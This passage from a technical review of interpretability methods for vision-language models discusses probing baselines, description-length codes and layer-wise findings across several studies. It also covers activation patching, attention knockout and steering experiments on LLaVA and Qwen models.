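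where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of 100 breeds and only two blocks. Without compression each label costs about 6.64 bits, so the first 100 cost 664. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct breed a probability of one half each time, the other 900 labels cost one bit each and the message is 1,564 bits long. At another layer the probability might be only 1/16, which costs four bits per label and 4,264 bits in all. Both layers could still give the same accuracy once the probe had seen all the data.

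A second version, the variational code, explicitly includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, so a complicated probe adds more to the code length than a simple one. Voita and Titov found that the two versions agree. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code lengths. Layer 0 holds word vectors without context, and the selectivities are calculated by subtraction.

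| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | -2.6 | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

Description length captures differences that accuracy misses. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. At layer 1, accuracy on the two kinds of tags differed by 5.6 points, while code length differed fivefold.

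Which layer best represents parts of speech depends on the measure. The real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, while selectivity is highest at layer 2. Code length is shorter when the real labels are easy to learn, whereas selectivity also increases when arbitrary labels are hard to learn. A paper that names a single best layer should state which measure it uses.

The online code uses the same kind of probe. Voita and Titov's schedule starts with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubles it each time, so it requires training ten probes per layer, or 320 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This still takes little compute because the hidden states are already on disk.

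### Random labels in multimodal models

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, applied a random-label control to multimodal models. They built VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts internal states from 16 families of vision-language models, and used it to probe eight models at the middle and last layers. The questions and images come from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. One group of questions has yes-or-no answers, and the other five are about colour, material, number, shape and size. A typical colour question asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as "the big brown thing".

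For each combination of model, layer and question group, they averaged the states of all input tokens and trained a probe with 512 hidden units to predict the correct answer. If each state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 2.1 million parameters, five times as many as the linear breed probe. They trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest, then trained a second probe on shuffled labels.

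On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and on MiniCPM-o, the main probe was almost perfect for many question groups and far more accurate than the control. Colour was the easiest property overall, and the main probe significantly outperformed the control on it at both layers in every model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap between main and control accuracy was "minor", though statistically significant in most cases. Sheta and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart but give no figure for the gap. With 2,000 test questions, a difference of four points around 50% would be significant at the usual 5% level, so we can infer little about the gap's size from its significance.

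They interpret LLaVA-1.5's small gap as a sign of weaker competence. That may be right, but averaging over all tokens puts this model at a disadvantage. In a prompt with 30 text tokens, the 576 image tokens make up about 95% of the average. Image tokens cannot draw on the question, so any answer the model computes can only appear in the text tokens. The number of image tokens differs between models, so averaging dilutes the answer more in some models than in others.

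A second experiment in the same paper suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B encodes colour quite well. Sheta and colleagues showed it images such as the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background, and compared its hidden states with those for reference images of each colour. The hidden states were clearly more similar for the matching colour, whether the match was with the word's meaning, the colour of the letters or the background. The small gap on CLEVR probably comes more from multi-step questions, or from the averaging, than from missing colour information.

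Their control has the limitation described above for photographs. Shuffling labels across individual examples mostly measures how often a probe would be right by chance. A main probe that scores higher than this control could still be getting some answers from the question. Shuffling answers within each question type would test for that.

### Token, pooling and module

Yu and Lee probed the last token of LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Sheta and colleagues probed the average of all its tokens. This choice alone could change a curve's shape. A breed probe on the last token starts at chance, but a probe on the average would probably start well above chance because, even before layer 1, the average contains everything the image encoder has passed on. A finding that the breed becomes decodable in the middle layers might therefore hold for the last token but not for the average.

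Researchers also have to choose which part of a layer to probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight points in each layer, including the outputs of the attention module, the normalisation steps and parts of the feed-forward network. The study ran more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models, always averaging over image patches or text tokens. No model received both images and text.

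Odonnat and colleagues used the hidden state after the final layer as their baseline. In the language models, moving to the hidden state at 60% of the depth changed average accuracy by between -1.1 and +1.3 points. Reading the normalised vector just before the feed-forward network at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the baseline. They picked this location after seeing the results, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. The normalised vector is as wide as the hidden state, and the model computes it by rescaling a running sum it already has. Rescaling cannot add information, so the difference within the layer reflects how easily the probe can access what is already there.

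In the vision models, the best location to probe was the activation inside the feed-forward network in 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the ordinary hidden state in 5.9%. This comparison is harder to interpret because the activation usually has more dimensions, which gives the probe more weights. The best depth also moved earlier as the test images were corrupted more severely, so it depends on the data even for a single model.

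It is not yet known whether these patterns hold when a model receives an image and a question together, but they already complicate comparisons between studies. Sheta and colleagues probe LLaVA-1.5 at the normalisation step after attention, roughly the location that did best in the language models, while Yu and Lee probe the hidden state after each layer. The two studies also differ in pooling, probe and the property they decode.

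### Baselines for a claim about a layer

A claim that a certain layer encodes something needs several comparisons, all made with the same token, pooling and module as the main probe.

| Baseline | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Always predict the most common label | The main probe does no better |
| Random labels | Randomise across a unit that recurs, or shuffle within each question | The control probe comes close to the main probe |
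| Untrained model | Keep the trained image encoder and randomise the language model's weights | The curve has the same height and shape |
| Image encoder's output | Train a probe on the image tokens before layer 1 | The layer's states are no easier to read than the image tokens were |
| Text without the image | Run the model on the question alone and probe its states | The probe still predicts the label |
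| Repeated seeds | Repeat with new starting weights, data splits and random labels | Results vary as much between runs as between layers |

The untrained model is a strict baseline because its attention modules still mix image tokens into the last token, though with arbitrary weights, so a probe may decode the breed well above chance. Only the part of the curve above this level can be credited to what the language model learned in training.

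The encoder baseline is the one exception to the rule about tokens, because it has to use the image tokens. Averaging them after the connecting network is a reasonable substitute and gives the probe the same number of inputs, 4,096. If that probe identified 85% of breeds and the last-token probe at layer 15 identified 80%, the language model would have carried the breed information forward without making it easier for a probe to read.

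A control that uses the text without the image matters little for Yu and Lee's breed probes, because Yu and Lee trained the probes with a single question. CLEVR's questions vary, and some answers may be more common after certain wordings, so the control is very important there.

Training with several random seeds matters more for probes with hidden layers than for linear probes, whose loss is convex. The choice of test images affects both. At 80% accuracy on 5,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so two layers that differ by half a point on a single test set may be indistinguishable.

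## Do other layer-wise studies find the same order of processing?

Researchers were comparing the layers of multimodal models before Yu and Lee proposed their stages. In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations*, Tao, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer of four models (Kosmos-2, LaVIT, Emu and Qwen-VL). The probe classified whether a caption described an image. The pairs came from COCO, a collection of more than 200,000 everyday photographs with five captions each. To make the task hard, Tao and colleagues drew 5,000 captions of other photographs and used the one most similar to the true caption as the mismatched caption.

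Accuracy peaked below the top layer in all four models, then declined towards the top. The best language-model layer was the 9th of 24 in Kosmos-2 (a relative depth of 0.38), the 23rd of 32 in LaVIT (0.72), the 20th of 40 in Emu (0.50) and the 18th of 32 in Qwen-VL (0.56).

Tao and colleagues suspected that the upper layers lose information about the whole input as they come to represent the next word. They tested this by probing for each of COCO's 80 object categories under two prompts, one with a list of every other kind of object in the picture and one without. The list made the missing object the natural next word. It improved the probes' performance in the upper layers but worsened it in the lowest layers. Kosmos-2's outputs also fit the explanation. When the list left out the people in a picture, the model's most common next words were "man", "people" and "woman". Without the list,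 its output began with "A" or "a" more than 96% of the time, whether or not anyone was in the picture.

In Kosmos-2, the object probes kept improving up to the second-to-last layer (relative depth 0.96), while the caption probe was best at a relative depth of 0.38. The probes used the same model and token position, so the best layer depended heavily on the label and the prompt.

The explanation fits the caption task less well. That prompt ended by asking whether the caption was right, so the next word should have been the label the probe was trained to predict. A model that answered well would have encoded that label in its top layer. Tao and colleagues suggest that these models, which had no fine-tuning for such tasks, often answered badly. If so, some of the decline may be specific to weak models of that period.

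### Answers, letters and preferences at the last token

Later work separates the content of an answer from the word that expresses it. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) turned seven image-classification datasets into ten-option questions and shuffled the letters, so that "dog" might be A in one question and B in the next. In three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured what share of each last-token state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class.

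In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share peaked at about 0.9 at layer 12 of 32. In the other two models, it peaked roughly halfway through the layers. In later layers the share fell below 0.4, because the states regrouped by the letter of the correct option. The class may still have been decodable there, since neighbours reflect only the largest differences between states.

Palacios and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct option on four question-answering benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, probe accuracy levelled off around layer 14, at about the full model's accuracy. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the state at an earlier layer, improved only in later layers. So a probe could predict the answer from the model's state before that state was in the form the output matrix needs.

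The layer 14 result is probably the best independent support for Yu and Lee's account, because they placed semantic reasoning in layers 12 to 15 of the same model. But the benchmark questions vary, so a text-only baseline would matter here, as it does for CLEVR.

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, probed omni-modal models, which take text, images and audio, to see which input they follow when the three contradict one another. For example, a sentence might describe a bird while the picture showed a vehicle and the recording was of a piano. The model had to choose the best description from three options, each matching one of the inputs. Eight of the ten models tested followed the image more than half the time. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, followed the text 52% of the time.

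For the models with public weights, Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict from the last token which input the model would follow. The labels were the model's own probabilities for the three options. They used 3,000 examples per model, balanced across the three preferences, and kept 300 of them for testing. Accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.55 in the first 30% of layers and rose sharply between 40% and 70% depth. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it rose from about 0.50 to about 0.90. Accuracy declined beyond 80% depth in every model.

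They describe the early layers as near chance and say the preference is absent there. But chance is one third, and with 300 test examples the standard error is about 0.027, so an accuracy of 0.55 is about eight standard errors above chance. In at least some models, the preference was partly readable well before the sharp rise.

The division of the accuracy curve into four phases (absent, emerging, peak and declining) adds little evidence of distinct stages, because almost any curve that rises steeply and then dips will produce these phases. The emerging phase starts at the first layer whose gain in accuracy is unusually large compared with the gains in the first 40% of layers. The peak phase contains the layers whose accuracy is within 5% of the maximum, and the declining phase begins once accuracy has dropped by more than 2% with at least two consecutive falls.

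Yan and colleagues also suggest that larger models form a preference at a shallower relative depth, because Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni had the earliest onsets. But these were also the only two models that favoured text, so either size or the kind of preference could explain the difference.

If the models answer with a letter, the answer format could explain the late decline. Yan and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so "A" sometimes stood for the image and sometimes for the text. A final state that encodes "A" is therefore a poor guide to the preferred input unless the probe can also recover the order of the options. This resembles the shift from class to letter that Palacios and colleagues observed.

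Yan and colleagues then used the best probe for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to study hallucinations, under a heading that claims modality preference causes them. Their evidence is a correlation: the probe gave a higher probability to the misleading input when the model hallucinated. The probe detected hallucinations well, with an average AUROC of 0.94 across three models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. However, they tested only questions whose correct answer was "no", so every hallucination was a "yes". A probe that picked up the coming "yes" could score well even if the preference for text had not caused the hallucination.

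### A diagnosis followed through the whole pipeline

The studies above start probing at the language model. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, also probed the image encoder and the connecting network, in 14 medical multimodal models. They used 780 breast ultrasound images (normal, benign or malignant), 746 CT images (with or without COVID-19) and 5,856 chest X-rays (normal or pneumonia). At each layer, they trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the diagnosis. They did this before and after fine-tuning each model on each dataset, which produced 84 curves.

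On ultrasound and CT images, accuracy usually rose through the encoder and then fluctuated near its peak. On chest X-rays, it sometimes fell steadily with depth. The connecting network changed accuracy very little. Accuracy followed no common pattern in the language model. Some curves dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, some stayed flat, and some declined gradually.

Zhu and colleagues interpret a drop followed by a recovery as a sign that the language model initially decodes the visual information poorly. For probes on image tokens, the recovery shows that the information was present throughout, because no other part of the input could have supplied it later.

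In two of the models, Lingshu-7B and Lingshu-32B, the depth at which the diagnosis seemed to emerge depended on whether the last token or the average of the image tokens was used. The last-token curve typically started lower and caught up in the middle and deeper layers.

To compare models, Zhu and colleagues condense each module's curve into a "feature health score":

$$\mathrm{FHS} = P_{\text{end}}\left(1 + \ln\frac{P_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}\,P_{\min}}}\right)\exp\left(-0.2\sum_i \frac{|P_{i+1}-P_i|}{P_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

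Here $P_i$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $i$, and the other terms are its accuracy at the module's first, worst and last layers. The logarithm raises the score when accuracy improves, and the exponential lowers it when accuracy fluctuates. A module that improves can therefore outscore a more accurate one. For example, a module that climbs steadily from 60% to 80% scores about 98, while one that stays at 90% scores 90. This may be why the image encoders average 104.8 on ultrasound and the connecting networks only 85.0, although accuracy barely changes across the connecting network. An encoder has more room to improve because accuracy is low in its first layers.

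The penalty also counts noise, since every small bump in a curve lowers the score. The final accuracies on ultrasound are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 images. The standard error at 85% accuracy would then be about 2.9 points, so small bumps may be due to chance.

The probe curves do not fully support the study's four "failure modes". One is a loss of detail in the connecting network, but Zhu and colleagues also report that this network neither helps nor harms the information relevant to the diagnosis. Their evidence about the image encoder is stronger because they retrained it. For ShizhenGPT-7B-VL on chest X-rays, a probe on the encoder's output reached 74.5%, while the encoder reached 88.3% when trained as a classifier. So the X-rays contained usable evidence that the probe could not get from the encoder's existing features.

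### Ranking encoder layers without a classifier

Training a probe requires labels. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether unlabelled images were enough to find the most useful layer of an image encoder. LLaVA-style models usually give the language model the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. Liu and colleagues tried the other layers in two video models, LLaVA-Video and Video-LLaVA, on seven tasks. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, another layer worked better than the usual one.

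Their shortcut takes 100 examples from a task and works on one encoder layer at a time. It averages the patch vectors of each example, which gives 100 vectors, then subtracts their common mean and scales each to the same length. The inner products of all pairs form a 100-by-100 matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ add up to one. Each eigenvalue is the share of the total spread along one direction. For $N$ examples and vectors of width $d$, the score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

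$$\hat{H} = -\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j}{\log \min(N,d)}$$

If all the examples lie along a single line, the score is 0. If they spread evenly over ten directions, it is $\log 10 / \log 100 = 0.5$. The layers with the highest scores are the candidates for a full test.

For LLaVA-Video, the three highest-scoring layers included the best one on all seven tasks, but for Video-LLaVA they did so on only two. Choosing the last three layers of each encoder would have matched that total of nine out of 14, including the best layer on six tasks for LLaVA-Video and three for Video-LLaVA. Entropy does follow the broad rise in usefulness with depth (its correlation with accuracy on one science benchmark was 0.85 for LLaVA-Video and 0.63 for Video-LLaVA), but the layer number also follows that rise.

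Spread also need not be relevant to the task, because images can differ in lighting and background as well as in whatever the question asks about. On a task about where a person is looking, Video-LLaVA's highest-scoring layer gave 26.5% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for its most accurate layer.

Liu and colleagues tried a second measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances among the images with the pattern among the questions. When measured after the connecting network, this distance was low for every layer, so it could not be used to choose among them. Both measures concern the encoder, so they cannot confirm or contradict findings about stages in the language model.

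### Geometry as a measure of change

A related approach measures how much the arrangement of the states changes from one layer to the next. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, did this for 31 text models on 30 tasks. None of the models took images, so the results are at most a guide to what to look for in multimodal models.

For each layer, they collect one vector per text and find the $r$ directions along which the vectors vary most. The number $r$ is just large enough to cover 95% of the variance in the final layer. Two layers $a$ and $b$ then differ by the angles $\theta_i$ between their sets of directions:

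$$d_{a,b} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \theta_i^2}$$

The distance between neighbouring layers is the "speed" of change. For three successive layers, the three distances form the sides of a triangle with area $A$, and the curvature at the middle layer is

$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{d_{1,2}\,d_{2,3}\,d_{1,3}}$$

If the directions keep turning the same way, the triangle is flat and the curvature is zero. High curvature means the representation has changed course.

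Jiang and colleagues add two measures that do not depend on these main directions. The first is the overlap between a text's nearest neighbours in adjacent layers. If a text has ten neighbours in each layer and eight are the same, the overlap is 8 out of 12 distinct texts, or 0.67. For the second, they group texts that lie close together and calculate how much information a layer's groups give about the final layer's groups, using a range of thresholds for "close".

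Curvature peaked at an average relative depth of 0.56 in encoder-based embedding models, 0.89 in decoder-based embedding models, and 0.78 in ordinary language models. Neighbourhoods became more stable in the later layers of the decoder-based embedding models and ordinary language models, but hardly at all in those of the encoder-based models.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether layers that change little are dispensable, by skipping them in five models on three tasks. Skipping 5% of the eligible layers at random lowered scores by 4.8% on average, while skipping the same share of layers, chosen because they best preserved neighbourhoods, lowered them by 9.5%. At larger cuts, choosing layers by their similarity to the final layer worked better than choosing at random. When a fifth of the layers were skipped, scores fell by 6.1% with this method and 12.1% with random choice. A layer can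 therefore leave neighbourhoods almost unchanged and still contribute to the model's performance.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, applied similar measures separately to image and text tokens in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. They measured the number of dimensions needed to describe local variation, entropy, and curvature. They defined curvature as the average angle between a token's successive updates, so their figure isn't comparable with Jiang and colleagues'. After a short adjustment, the image tokens stabilized on all three measures, while the text tokens kept changing through all the layers. This agrees with *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which reports that vision-language models compress image representations into fewer dimensions in the early layers.

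Ghosh and colleagues checked whether this stability mattered by combining image tokens from an earlier layer with text tokens from a later one and letting the model continue. Captions kept nearly the same meaning however far apart the layers were. When the text tokens came from the earlier layer instead, the captions got steadily worse as the gap grew.

### Where the findings line up

In the table, depth runs from 0 at the input of the module in question to 1 at its last layer.

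| Study | Models | What it reads | Label or measure | Examples | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Four multimodal models | Last token | Does the caption match? | Caption pairs from COCO | Best at 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Tao and colleagues | Kosmos-2 | Last token | Objects present | COCO images | Best at 0.96 |
| Palacios and colleagues | Three multimodal models | Last token | Neighbours of the same class | Seven datasets | Peak at about 0.4 to 0.5 |
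| Palacios and colleagues | The same three | Last token | Correct option | 2,000 per benchmark | Levels off at about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Yan and colleagues | Open omni-modal models | Last token | Input the model follows | 3,000 per model | Rises at 0.4 to 0.7, falls after 0.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 14 medical models | Image tokens and last token | Diagnosis | 746 to 5,856 images per dataset | No common depth in the language model |
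| Ghosh and colleagues | Three multimodal families | Image and text tokens | Geometry | Images from one benchmark | Image tokens settle early, text tokens do not |
| Liu and colleagues | Two video models | Image encoder only | Model accuracy with each layer's output | 500 to 3,000 per task | Best at 0.83 to 1.00 of the encoder |
| Jiang and colleagues | 31 text models | One vector per text | Curvature | 30 tasks | Peak at 0.56, 0.89 and 0.78 by type |

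The studies fairly consistently find that useful information is often easiest to read before the last layer. The same pattern appears in text models, where Odonnat and colleagues found the best depth to be about 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and about halfway through Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Language models learn to predict the next word at every text position, and preparing for that prediction could explain much of this. If so, a label that differs from the next word, such as an animal's class or the preferred input, should become harder to read in the late layers, while a label that matches the output should not. The results of Palacios and colleagues fit this prediction, since neighbours of the same class became rare in the late layers but the probe for the correct option levelled off. The late decline may therefore depend as much on the label the researcher chooses as on the model.

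Agreement on the boundaries between stages is much weaker. Even with one label, one token position and one kind of probe, Tao and colleagues' best layers ranged in depth from 0.38 to 0.72. Across studies, a difference of 0.2 in depth could come from either the models or the change of label. Boundaries may be similar within a family of models. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works best for a given kind of visual concept are similar in the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but differ between families. Settling the question would require running the same images and prompts through several families and probing each for several labels at several token positions.

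Counting models also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Ten of the 14 medical models use a Qwen language model, and at least three of the omni-modal models come from the same developer. Their curves could look alike because of these shared origins.

In a hundred unrelated models, a last-token probe for the preferred input could become more accurate at half depth whether that token itself weighs the picture against the text or copies a result from the question's tokens. Repeating the experiment would therefore give stronger evidence of where the preference becomes readable, but it would not make either mechanism more likely than the other.

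## How do interventions test whether information is used?

Researchers have to intervene while the model runs to find out whether it compares the picture with the text at the last token or copies a result there from the question's tokens. Activation patching, attention knockout and steering intervene in different ways and test different things. Their results on the same model can appear to contradict each other.

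### Activation patching

Suppose a model is given a picture of a circle and the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?" A second picture shows a square of the same colour in the same place. The researcher runs the model on both pictures with the same question and stores the hidden states. She then runs the circle again, but at one layer she replaces the states of some chosen tokens with those from the square's run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes to "square", later layers must have used shape information from the replaced states.

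Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, define the patched states at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde{x}_k) & \text{if } k \in G \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the original input, $\tilde{x}$ the alternative one and $G$ the chosen group of token positions. They measure the effect with a restoration score:

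$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{alternative}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability the model assigns, in the named run, to the correct answer for the alternative input. If the probability of "square" is 0.1 when the model is given the circle, 0.9 when it is given the square and 0.7 after patching, the score is (0.7 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.75. The patch produces three quarters of the change that swapping the pictures produces.

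The architecture fixes the score at both ends of the network. Before layer 1, only the image tokens differ between the two runs, so patching all of them gives a score of 1. After the last layer, only the last token's state affects the next word, so patching that token gives 1 and patching any other gives 0. Only the scores at the layers in between can show how long the image tokens keep their influence and whether the question's tokens ever acquire any.

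### Attention knockout

An attention module adds a mask to its raw scores before the softmax function turns them into weights. In a knockout, the researcher sets chosen entries of the mask to minus infinity:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = M_{ij} - \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}[(i,j) \in r]$$

Here position $i$ attends to position $j$, and $r$ is the set of pairs to block. Blocked pairs get a weight of zero, and softmax redistributes their weight over the remaining pairs. If the last token normally gives a weight of 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to other tokens, blocking the image raises the question's weight to 0.6 and that of the other tokens to 0.4. A knockout therefore strengthens the remaining connections as well as removing the blocked ones.

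A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model needs the blocked connection. If accuracy stays the same, the model may never have used the connection, or it may get the same information another way.

### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Information about the picture can reach the last token by two main routes. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the image tokens to the last token. In the text-mediated pathway, it passes first to the question's tokens and then to the last token. Knockout experiments by Neo and colleagues suggested that models use the direct pathway to recognise objects, while those by Zhang and colleagues suggested that they use the text-mediated pathway across several tasks.

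Salazar and colleagues suspected that the task and the type of intervention could explain the disagreement. They studied Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (relations), and locating an object in the picture (localization). For each task they drew 400 images of coloured shapes on a white background, so that they could build pairs that differed in a single feature. For recognition they also paired photographs of different objects that came with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" For the spatial tasks they paired each photograph with its mirror image, which swapped left and right. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

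In one experiment, researchers patched all the question's tokens at every layer, so that these tokens carried information from one picture while the image tokens carried information from the other. The answer showed which picture's information the model had used. The table compares these results with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked attention at every layer.

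| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Last token blocked from the image | Question's tokens blocked from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | -2.7 |
| Relations | Shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | -10.5 |
| Relations | Photographs | 91.4% | -1.5 | -34.9 |
| Localization | Shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
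| Localization | Photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | -18.3 |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For recognition, patching the image tokens still had an effect deep into the network, while patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens had an effect in the early layers. In the middle layers the effect shifted to the question's tokens, and from then on patching the image tokens changed nothing. So the model normally recognises objects through the direct pathway and works out spatial relations through the text-mediated one.

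Localization followed the direct pathway for shapes and the text-mediated one for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because photographs contain distracting objects, so the model has to find the right object before it can report its position. They did not run the fairly simple check of adding distractors to the shape images.

The knockouts alone would have been misleading about recognition. In every pair of shape images, the answer followed the image tokens, yet preventing the last token from attending to them did not reduce accuracy. Salazar and colleagues conclude that when they block the direct pathway, the model answers through the text-mediated one.

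They tested whether the question's tokens hold enough information for the model to answer correctly by replacing the picture with random noise and inserting the question tokens' states from a run with the real picture. Accuracy was 100% on all three shape tasks, 81.9% for recognition in photographs, and about 95% for relations and localization in photographs. The question's tokens must therefore carry the object's identity even when the model does not normally use the information stored there.

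One of these results also shows how much depends on the measure. For localization with shapes, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was only 0.08. To compute accuracy, Salazar and colleagues took the likeliest of the four allowed answers (top, bottom, left and right), whereas the score uses the probability of the right answer among all words. The model's actual first choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. (Even with the real picture it was "center" in 184.)

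The case for rerouting has a gap, though. Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the prompt's template markers, such as the one that opens the model's turn. They point out that information could pass through these markers when they prevent the last token from reading the question. The same applies when they prevent it from reading the image, because a marker after the question could collect the object's identity from the image tokens and pass it on. The noise experiment makes rerouting through the question plausible, but blocking the markers as well would test it more directly.

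Redundancy also exists among the individual modules of a model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, added enough noise to the image tokens of five models to bring their accuracy down to chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward module at a time to its normal output and calculated its indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

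where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, before softmax. When they restored a whole group of modules together, the joint effect was on average only 32% as large as the individual effects added up. At that ratio, five modules that each recover 2 points would together recover about 3.2 points instead of 10. Removing one module from such a group may change very little, even if the model uses that module for every picture.

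### How far the routes generalise

The same pathway dominated in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B as in the 4B model, for every task and image type. The result was least clear-cut in the 8B model, where 20.5% of answers about relations between shapes followed the image tokens. InternVL3.5-4B also showed the same pattern, with somewhat lower restoration scores.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Yu and Lee also probed, are harder to reconcile. Salazar and colleagues report the same overall pattern from patching, except that localization was text-mediated for shapes too. But when they blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image, the model's accuracy at recognising shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Blocking the last token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. If LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the direct pathway for recognition,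 it is odd that blocking the text-mediated pathway does far more damage. Perhaps the last token can find the relevant visual information only when the question's tokens are in their usual state, and a knockout at all layers disturbs that state. Or LLaVA-1.5 may rely on the question's tokens more than patching suggests.

The replication is weak for relations between shapes, because LLaVA-1.5 got only 28.5% right, compared with 24.8% without the picture. Many of the pairs it answered correctly on both images may have been lucky guesses.

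Salazar and colleagues conclude that knockout tests necessity (whether the model can answer without a connection) and that paired patching tests usual use (which tokens the model reads from in an ordinary run). The noise experiment tests sufficiency, or whether the question's tokens are enough by themselves. This division seems right, with a small qualification about use. If the answer always follows the image tokens when they conflict with the question's tokens, the model clearly gives more weight to the image tokens. But in an ordinary run the two agree, and the question's tokens might still add something that the conflict hides.

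### Answer choices can change the route

Most of these experiments used an open prompt, which ended "Answer with a single word." Salazar and colleagues repeated them with a prompt that listed the choices, for example "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle." The model recognised every shape under both prompts. Patching the question's tokens in the middle layers never changed the answer under the open prompt, but often did when the choices were listed. Recognition had shifted towards the text-mediated pathway. Listing the choices made little difference for relations and localization, where the dominant pathway stayed the same.

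The pathway did not change when Salazar and colleagues reworded each question in several ways, such as replacing "in relation to" with "with respect to". For shapes, 86.5% to 98% of answers about relations followed the question's tokens, and all answers about recognition or localization followed the image tokens.

When Yu and Lee replaced "yes or no" with "1 or 0", they assumed that the model reasons in the same way under both prompts and only formats the answer differently. The recognition result shows that this assumption needs testing, because a change in how a prompt asks for an answer can alter the route even when the model answers correctly either way. Their comparison may still hold, since both of their prompts restrict the answer to two options, while Salazar and colleagues compared a restricted prompt with an open one.

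The test would be simple to set up. A photograph of a dog and one of a plane would make a suitable pair, because the correct answer to "Does the image show an animal?" is different for each. If patching the question's tokens had its effect at the same layers whether the answer format was "yes or no" or "1 or 0", Yu and Lee's assumption would be much better supported.

### Steering with an average difference

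In patching, the new state comes from one particular alternative picture. In steering, researchers add a vector that is meant to represent a concept in general. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. For a concept such as "cat", they took pairs of images with and without a cat and averaged the difference between the last token's states at layer $\ell$:

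$$v^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^\ell(x_i^+) - h^\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

They then ran the model on another image, with the vector added to the hidden state:

$$h^\ell \leftarrow h^\ell + \alpha v^\ell$$

The experiment tested whether adding a vector, the average difference over $N = 100$ pairs, is sufficient to make the model produce the concept. The vector was added at a strength of $\alpha = 1$, meaning without rescaling, and GPT-4o judged whether the resulting text expressed the concept.

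Deng and colleagues did this at each layer of six models and reported the success rate at the best layer. The average across models was 0.754 for emotions, 0.587 for entities (objects such as a cat or an apple), 0.257 for visual styles and 0.253 for abstract concepts such as justice. They infer that emotions have clearly separate representations and abstract concepts do not.

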